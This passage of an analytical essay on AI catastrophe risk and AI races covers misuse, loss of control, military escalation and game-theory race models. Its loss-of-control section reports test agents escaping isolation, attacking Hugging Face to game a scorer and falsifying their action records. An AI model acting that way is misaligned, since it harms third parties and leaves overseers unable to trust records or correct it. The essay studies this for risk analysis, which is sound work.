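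A cyberattack avoids most of these physical obstacles, and attackers already use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to target about 30 organisations, with AI doing most of the work and people stepping in for a few decisions. The group broke into only a small number of the organisations.

A cyberattack would be hard to scale up to a global catastrophe. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, a thousandth of the $10 trillion in Cernev's definition of a global catastrophe. To cause anywhere near 10 million deaths, attackers would have to shut down electricity, water or hospitals in many countries and keep them shut down while engineers tried to restore them. AI could help attackers find more weaknesses at once, but also help engineers repair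 them.

Without an agreement between states, the least careful developer sets the level of protection against misuse. One company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and can close the accounts of people who keep making them. But if a competitor abroad releases an equally capable model for anyone to download, users can remove its refusals and run it without monitoring.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If this also holds for dangerous skills, a careful company's protections delay public access to those skills by about a year. The gap might be longer in biology, because Epoch measured general performance and developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data. A rule against releasing models with dangerous skills would have to cover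 every developer close to the frontier, wherever it is based, because a single exempt developer could make the skills publicly available.

### Loss of control

AI systems would be out of control if they acted against people's intentions and people could no longer correct or stop them. To cause a catastrophe, the systems would have to get around their safeguards, keep running after people noticed, and gain enough resources or influence to do enormous harm.

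Between March and June 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. The next month, OpenAI had an incident uncomfortably close to this.

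On 8 July OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal model. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and shared an unauthorised message board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

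Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a way to trick the program that scored the test. They attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find clues there about how the scoring worked.

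The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the records of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they researched ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. Where agents gave a reason for wanting to tamper with their records, it was always to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. That is only mildly reassuring, because people would rely on the same records to find out what the agents had done.

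Working together made the agents more capable. One agent organised hundreds of others by giving them assignments, which they often divided further. Others persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that would help the group but probably ruin those agents' own results. Wijk and colleagues think that even long-running agents of similar ability, working alone, would probably not have achieved some of the group's results. A company that tests agents one at a time could therefore underestimate what they can do together.

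More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, partly because they tended to help their peers. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Since they could evidently tell that it was wrong, teaching them right from wrong would not have been enough to prevent it.

The attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators, and after the agents found little of use about the scorer. The agents had not prepared to survive elsewhere, and Wijk and colleagues describe no aim larger than passing the test. To cause a catastrophe, a group like this would need lasting access to computing power and a way to do damage on a vast scale while people tried to shut it down. The weakest step in the loss-of-control argument is still the claim that agents could keep going after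 people discovered them, but there is now less reason to trust isolation to stop them well before that point.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The outside investigators told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never planned to release. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would therefore have come too late to prevent the incident.

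The public knows a good deal about this incident because OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted records. OpenAI kept the right to remove confidential information, but Wijk and colleagues said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to search companies' training data, partly to learn how often such behaviour occurred before anyone noticed.

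Another company or state could have the same kind of incident and not disclose it, and its rivals may then repeat the mistake with a more capable system. Aviation became safer partly because investigators publish the causes of crashes, so every airline can learn from them. No binding international agreement ensures that lessons from AI incidents are shared this way, and companies and governments that fear helping their competitors have a reason to keep incidents secret.

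### A safety argument that depends on weakness

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to how Anthropic trained the models.

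METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May about the research section of Anthropic's February report, which relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk.

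This is about the best evidence available for the coordination claim, at least for loss of control. A system that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, unless something else keeps it safe. Developers would need to show that their monitoring and training had improved enough to compensate, and METR did not think Anthropic had shown that.

The review doesn't specify how much more capable the models would have to become. It might take one more generation or several, and a capable system with good intentions would not be dangerous in this way. But a developer that is rushing could reach the dangerous level before replacing the old safety argument, and without an agreement between states, no developer has to wait until it has a replacement.

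### Military crises

A false missile warning of the kind Willis and colleagues imagined could start a nuclear war only if armed forces depended on AI for warnings or analysis, leaders acted before anyone found the mistake, and the other side responded in a way that made things worse.

One person can break this chain, as Stanislav Petrov did during the false alarm of 1983. Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, doubted the warning because it showed only a handful of missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve many more. An AI system could make a false warning harder to doubt if it combined several sources into one confident summary. It could also help an officer question the warning by comparing it with other evidence faster than the officer could.

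Some experimental evidence suggests that AI advice could be dangerous. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in a few cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and a simulation with no real victims may bring out behaviour that a careful military adviser would never show. The study is a good reason not to let a model run a crisis, but it didn't measure how likely generals are to follow a model's advice.

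That last step is the weakest, because leaders of nuclear-armed states have strong reasons to decide for themselves whether to launch. However, AI could influence the decision without controlling any weapon, for instance by shaping the intelligence that leaders read or leaving them less time to think.

A government might also act out of fear of falling behind. METR, with unusual access to Anthropic, could say only that progress there was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before. If that continued for two years, the company would make between 2.6 and 6 years of progress at the old pace. A rival government sees less than METR did, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence so that competitors could not use it. That government might conclude that its opponent was about to gain a decisive military advantage, and sabotage data centres or threaten war to prevent this.

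For that to happen, leaders would have to believe that the advantage was real and that an attack would stop it. They would have good reasons to doubt both, since a country can rebuild data centres, and nuclear missiles would still deter an opponent with better software. But leaders have gone to war over mistaken estimates of an enemy's strength before. Without inspections or shared measurements, each side has to guess how far ahead the other is, and may think it prudent to assume the worst.

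### Institutions that stop working for people

Some people worry less about a sudden disaster than about people slowly losing influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, these institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted, even if the AI systems always obeyed orders.

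Each step could look sensible at the time. A tax office might let AI decide routine appeals because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Officials would then lose the skill to judge such cases themselves, and later the confidence to overrule the system. If this happened across courts, armies, newspapers and banks, people might still vote and own property but have little influence over how society worked.

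A small group could also seize power much faster. Dictators have always depended on many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. A president or company head with reliable AI systems for surveillance, administration and combat would need far fewer people.

There is little evidence for either version. OpenAI's figures show AI taking over some of the work of highly paid researchers, but its staff still choose the questions and can stop using the AI. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the centralisation of power among the gravest AI risks, but that was a forecast and doesn't show that it has begun.

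The hardest part to explain is why the loss would become permanent, particularly within ten years. Voters can reverse a policy they dislike, and a business can hire people again. Reversal would become difficult only if AI systems or their owners controlled the means of changing course, such as elections, the press or the police. A sudden seizure of power could give them that control within a decade more easily than gradual dependence could.

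Competition between states makes it harder to keep people in charge of important decisions. A country that required this even where AI is faster might relax the rule if its rivals did not do the same, for fear of becoming poorer or losing a war. An international agreement could reduce that fear, but it could also help existing governments entrench themselves if they agreed to limit everyone's AI except their own.

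### The case for AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case against expecting sudden catastrophe. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but turning it into useful products takes longer, and organisations then take years to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

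They expect adoption of AI to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because users there demand evidence and regulators can block its use. They also think benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is in real work.

Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate defenses against misuse at the points where attacks reach their targets. A request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email filter can scan messages for signs of fraud. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

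On loss of control, they expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a system that misbehaved would lose that trust long before it could do great harm. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and worry more about inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy, so their view does little to rule out the gradual failure of institutions.

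METR's latest results partly support them. Models were much weaker on tasks that required judgement, and Kapoor told reporters that this did not surprise him. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with internal company data also fits their view.

The argument that adoption will be slow is less convincing when AI companies are the users. They can give their researchers a new model the day it is ready, without the approvals a hospital would need or the retraining a factory would need. If METR is right that research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, adoption has been fast in the industry that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Fast adoption there could bring more capable systems sooner, even if the rest of the economy took decades to use them.

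The Hugging Face incident weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about trust. Nobody had put the agents in charge of anything important. OpenAI was testing them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want a careful company to do, and the test led to an attack on another company. Market discipline could not have helped much either, because the main model was never for sale. But the agents caused nothing close to a global catastrophe, which fits the view that control over critical systems is hard to acquire and that harm usually falls well short of disaster.

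This provides little evidence about how physically difficult a biological attack would be. To learn more, researchers would have to compare how well people do laboratory work with and without AI, using harmless organisms.

Slow adoption does not always make people safer, because defenders have to adopt AI too. A hospital may need months to approve a tool that finds flaws in its network, while a criminal can use the same tool the day it comes out. The hospital's caution might protect patients from an unreliable diagnosis but leave its computers exposed to attack.

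## Why would rivals take risks that none of them wants?

A developer that spends six extra months testing a model bears the whole burden of the delay, but everyone benefits from the lower risk, including its rivals. If being first is valuable enough, the developer may skip the tests even though it would prefer that everyone ran them. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Researchers can use these game-theory models to work out when rivalry would make a given danger worse, but not how dangerous AI is, because they have to assume the danger at the start.

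### A race between two developers

The numbers in the illustration below are invented, but its payoffs follow the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

Two developers compete to build a very powerful AI system. Each values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A safe win by the rival is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a developer minds losing. At e = 0, a developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a safe win by the rival as bad as a disaster.

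Each developer can work carefully or fast. A careful winner causes a disaster 5% of the time, and a fast winner does so with probability q. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time.

Suppose q is 20%. If both are careful, each can expect 0.95 × (1 − e/2). If one switches to fast work, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 from its own safe wins, plus 0.1 × 0.95 × (1 − e) from its rival's safe wins.

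| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Developer's payoff if e = 0.2 | Developer's payoff if e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | Careful | 0.855 | 0.475 |
| Fast | Careful | 0.796 | 0.720 |
| Careful | Fast | 0.671 | 0.095 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.720 | 0.400 |

When e is 1, each developer does better by working fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore work fast and get 0.400 each, with a 20% chance of disaster. If both had been careful, they would have got 0.475 each, with a 5% chance of disaster. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

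When e is 0.2, each developer does best by copying its rival. It is stable for both to be careful or for both to be fast, since neither would gain by changing alone. This is an assurance problem, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Both developers prefer the careful outcome, but each will choose care only if it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that the other will too.

With q still at 20%, care is always best if e is below about 0.05. The game is an assurance problem if e is between about 0.05 and 0.36, and a prisoner's dilemma if e is higher. So rivals can end up in a race that both regret even if they don't hate each other.

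If we keep e at 1 and change the danger of fast work instead, the results are these:

| Chance that a fast winner causes disaster (q) | What bitter rivals do |
| --- | --- |
| 5% to 47% | Both work fast (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 47% to 81% | Both careful or both fast, depending on trust |
| Above 81% | Both work carefully, whatever they expect of each other |

Bitter rivals would therefore choose fast work even if it raised the chance of disaster from 5% to 45%. If fast work raised it to 50% instead, they might be safer, because they could trust each other to be careful and the risk would stay at 5%.

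This depends heavily on how much speed developers gain by cutting corners. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 55% of the time, care would always be best at q = 20%, even for bitter rivals. The mechanism behind the coordination claim is therefore plausible, but it works only if rushing gives a real advantage and rivals think the danger is low enough to accept.

### More teams and more information

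Armstrong and colleagues' model allows any number of teams. Each team starts with a random skill between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, skill mostly decides who wins, but if μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

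They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The calculation is easiest when teams don't know anybody's skill, even their own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win instead of a loss is worth s × e. But one of n equal teams wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

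s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

If s is below its maximum, doubling the number of teams halves it, and so does doubling the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
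| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ for AI and no real precaution removes all risk. The comparisons are more useful.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

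More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams can't tell whether they are behind, because they then have no special reason to gamble. When teams know everyone's skill, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close. Openness can be safer than secrecy when enmity is low, as in the third row of the table, but it can also be more dangerous, as in the fourth.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the ignorant case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which method would solve it. That no longer describes frontier AI companies very well. They publish test scores when they release a model, so rivals know roughly how capable each company's models are, though not what the company is holding back.

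### Luck, secrecy and races between states

In that model the team with the best score always wins, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore give the weaker side a chance. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, again measured as capability minus safety, the chance that the state with k₁ wins is

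exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead matters more to who wins, since a state gives up safety only if doing so improves its chance of winning. In the model's main example, letting states know each other's capabilities makes the race safer if decisiveness, m, is below 6, and more dangerous if it is above 6. Some laggards learn that they are too far behind for rushing to help, so they take more care. But some rivals learn that they are almost level, and if a tiny lead will decide the race, both cut their precautions sharply.

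The risk also rises if the eventual loser can cause a disaster. Each state's precautions then protect it less, because the other's mistakes can also harm it, so each state takes fewer precautions. This seems closer to the situation with AI than a model in which only the winner can cause a disaster. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, and a developer that never takes the lead could have a similar accident.

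If one state is less concerned about disasters than its rival, the rival becomes less careful too. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to be less concerned than democracies, by analogy with evidence that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war.

They compare the model with several past races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered the Soviet Union had four. Fear of a rival that was not ahead also drove the first nuclear programme. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

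The bomb project also fits the result on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. As the estimates narrowed and success looked close, the work became more secretive and hurried.

These cases make the model easier to understand, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations and classified them afterwards. The missile race also fits the model awkwardly, because it shows that fear of being behind makes a state spend more, not that it makes the state's engineers less careful.

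### When disaster is worse than defeat

Both models treat a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Most people would probably consider human extinction much worse than American or Chinese dominance. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by giving a disaster a cost C that can exceed the value of winning.

Their two states are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, and one may be ahead. Each state either races or pauses. A racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and a pausing winner has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

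C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here r is the 15% risk, σ is the uncertainty about the technology, and P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A disaster therefore doesn't have to be as harmful to justify pausing if the state is ahead, if losing would harm it less, or if nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence. A separate formula gives the higher level of harm at which the state should pause even if its rival races.

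For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. In between, they face an assurance problem, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. With σ = 0.2, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. It can therefore take much less fear of disaster to make an agreement possible than to make pausing alone sensible.

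Roussel and colleagues also find a pattern they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose that C is 2, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader, which has the most to lose from an accident, does best to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard can then raise its own chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing.

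The model's main weakness is its definition of a pause. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk, which amounts to a slower race with perfect safety. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for both states and might end with the safety problem unsolved, so the model makes pausing look more attractive than it would be.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly fear a loss of control, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. Their evidence, mostly open letters, opinion polls and government summits, shows that concern has spread, but not how much military or economic advantage any leader would give up. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

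Other models differ mainly in what they assume would happen without a race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. They conclude that both will tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable if the risk is greater. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, compares building superintelligence with a world in which nobody builds it. If the rival holds off, building it alone pays only when the chance of doom is below

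gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from doom)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is a 10% chance of doom, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Above the limit, the race is an assurance problem. One reader replied that a leader who hopes AI will defeat ageing might value winning enormously, which would raise the limit. The arithmetic is sound, but people can disagree about the ratio as much as about the chance of doom.

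### When rivals disagree about the danger

Uncertainty about the danger changes the game between rivals when they disagree about how large the danger is. One developer's uncertainty does not change the game by itself because, as in the earlier example of the safety measure, only a developer's average estimate of the danger affects its choice.

Suppose e is 1, and one developer, the optimist, puts q at 20% while its rival, the pessimist, puts it at 60%. The optimist sees a prisoner's dilemma and will work fast whatever its rival does. The pessimist sees an assurance problem and would be careful if it could count on the optimist to be careful too, but it can't. It expects a payoff of 0.095 from careful work against a fast rival and 0.200 from fast work, so it also works fast. By its own estimate, it has joined a race with a 60% chance of ending in disaster, when careful work by both would have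 kept the risk at 5%.

A more frightened pessimist, one that put q at 85%, would work carefully but achieve little by it. The optimist would then win nine times out of ten, so the pessimist would still put the chance of disaster at 77%.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors decides what happens to all of them. The curse gets worse as the number of actors grows. Suppose each bitter rival has a 30% chance of estimating q at below 47%, where working fast becomes the best choice whatever the others do. If their estimates are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 51% with two rivals and 83% with five. Real developers read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent and the gap between two rivals and five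 would be smaller.

Disagreement about how dangerous AI is can make it more dangerous if the people who disagree are the ones competing to build it. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI anywhere from about one in a million to 37%. That spread is not itself evidence that AI is dangerous. But if the leaders of rival companies or states are equally divided, some will see no reason to slow down, and the others will know it, which can rule out restraint that would otherwise be stable.

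Even rivals that agree about the danger may not know that they agree. If both put q at 60%, each still needs to be about 48% confident that the other will be careful before being careful itself. Private fear does little to create that confidence, because each side has to see that the other is afraid too and believe that the other isn't faking it to slow its rival down.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

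In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race for superintelligence without assuming that AI is likely to escape control. Advocates of an American race typically say that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

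Racing also increases the danger of war. If superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear deterrent, a rival that saw the United States close to building it might attack data centres or chip factories first. The United States could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or the rival expected to win the race. But a rival that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, and a project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. A rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave no spare time for safety.

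If these beliefs are correct, loss of control is also more dangerous. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. A narrow lead would become a decisive advantage only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to catch up or interfere, and that speed would leave engineers the least time to work out how to control it.

A country that won the race and kept control of its AI would still be at risk, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory, for example, might lead to the end of democracy in the United States, even if the aim was to protect it.

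Katzke and Futerman admit that a selfish state could still choose to race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It should therefore build it. An agreement could change that decision by reducing the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%. The risk of war could also change it, if racing added more than 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe by making war more likely.

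They conclude that the race is an assurance problem. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. On the reading that fits their definition, a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will too, so they think even fairly poor methods of checking on the rival would be enough. But the threshold is this low because the example sets the reward for mutual restraint at 10. In the illustration above, with less generous payoffs, developers needed to be 45% or 48% confident.

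The argument works well against someone who wants to race because they believe in a decisive advantage. It is much weaker against a government that wants better AI for economic growth or ordinary military strength, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The argument also doesn't show that states will stop racing. In an assurance problem, mutual racing is stable, just as mutual restraint is, even though it leaves everyone worse off. Leaders also have to believe in the dangers before they will hold back, because a leader who believes only in the decisive advantage still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

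Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, name similar dangers: a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or help create AI that nobody controls. They are less sure that a rival would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Disbelief in superintelligence would make an attack less likely, but it would also make leaders careless about losing control of AI, so it is hard to say whether it lowers the overall risk.

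They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and worry that Americans could start a race by insisting that one is under way. This is the assurance problem. A country that would prefer mutual restraint will race if it wrongly believes that its rival is racing, which then gives the rival a good reason to race too.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single round, but companies release new systems several times a year and can respond to what their rivals did last time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives conditions under which repeated play can sustain cooperation when each side threatens to stop cooperating for good if the other cheats. If each new generation of AI is a separate race with the same payoffs as in the illustration with e at 1 and q at 20%, a developer gains 0.245 by cheating once, then loses 0.075 in every later round because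 its rival stops being careful. The threat deters cheating if there is always at least a 77% chance of another round, or about 88% if the rival takes an extra round to notice the cheating.

Repetition therefore helps most when cheating is easy to see and no single round is decisive. If one side believes the next system will settle the contest, the threat of future punishment loses its force just when the danger is greatest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that accumulate as AI develops could create conditions for cooperation.

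Nearly all the models also treat a country as one person with one set of goals. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president has to think about an election every four years, which may favour quick results over the country's long-term interest. Rendall and colleagues note that technology companies lobby for policies that treat AI as a race with China. A company may gain from a race that harms its own country, while another may want regulation that imposes limits it would never adopt alone. The models assume that competition can make companies less careful, but evidence is needed to establish whether it does.

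Safety research complicates the models too, because a discovery by one developer can protect all of them. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share AI safety methods for the same reason that no state gains if its rival loses control. In the illustration, if bitter rivals are already working fast and shared research cuts q from 20% to 10%, the chance of disaster halves.

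But safer methods can also lead rivals to speed up. Suppose q is 60% and both developers are careful because they trust each other, so the risk is 5%. If research lowers q to 40%, working fast becomes the best choice for each of them, and the risk rises to 40%. This possibility is a poor reason to keep safety research secret when the rivals are already racing, but it does suggest that researchers should prioritize methods that make careful work faster over those that only make fast work less dangerous.

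Finally, one side may have a lead too large for the other to close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's skill is known, the leader takes full precautions if its lead is at least e. This supports the best argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States build a healthy lead over China and then use part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might not wait quietly while this happened, and that an American government might not use its lead for safety.

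According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report from earlier research that a wider gap between bitter enemies can make the race more dangerous. A country that expects to lose everything by coming second has little reason to be careful, even if rushing gives it only a small chance of winning.

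## Does competition in fact make developers and governments less careful?

The ideal test of whether competition makes developers less careful would be to observe one developer working on one technology, first without a strong rival and then with one. Nobody has run that experiment, and most of the evidence on AI is much weaker. Companies that face different amounts of competition also differ in their staff, products and beliefs about risk, and any of these could explain why one is more careful than another.

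Google's response to ChatGPT was close to an accidental test of this kind. By 2021 Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the public, partly for fear that it would give false or offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews of AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the next month.

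The technology hardly changed in those weeks but the competition changed enormously, so this is strong evidence that a rival can make a company accept more risk. Some of the change may have come from Google learning, through ChatGPT, that millions of people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes. The main risk was also embarrassment rather than catastrophe. Haste still cost Google's parent company about $100 billion of its market value in a day, after an early advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope.

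### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it would then need. Three of these frameworks, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, include terms about competitors. OpenAI announced its clause in April 2025. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026, and the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July.

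| Company | If rivals do this | The company does this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements, if it announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully |
| Google | Offer equally capable public models with few safeguards | May conclude that its own release adds little risk of misuse |
| Anthropic | All show strong safety measures | Will delay its most capable models until it matches those measures |
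| Anthropic | Fall well behind | Will delay its most capable models until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's terms are the most revealing because they replaced a stricter promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral promises made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

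This is direct evidence that competition weakened a safety rule, but weaker evidence about behaviour. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, and it remains free to pause. Competitors are also convenient to blame, and Anthropic might have wanted more freedom even without them. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have brought extra requirements.

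The new terms fit the assurance problem from the race models, in which each developer is willing to be careful if the others are. But Anthropic asks for strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model. The developers in the earlier illustration needed only about 45% confidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its condition is met.

Google's reasoning about misuse is sound up to a point, because protecting one model achieves little once an equally capable unprotected one is public. But every other company can reason the same way, so one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

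The argument also fails for loss of control, because a second system that might escape adds its own danger. Google's framework reflects this difference by listing rivals' safeguards as a consideration when Google judges the risk of misuse, but not when it judges whether a model that can automate AI research is safe to use. In both cases, however, Google may accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends if that protection matches what other developers provide for similar models.

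Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. The conditions are stricter than the sentence critics most often quote would suggest, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The clause may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In any case, a clause that allows a company to relax a safeguard is weaker evidence than a case in which a company has relaxed one.

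### Shorter tests

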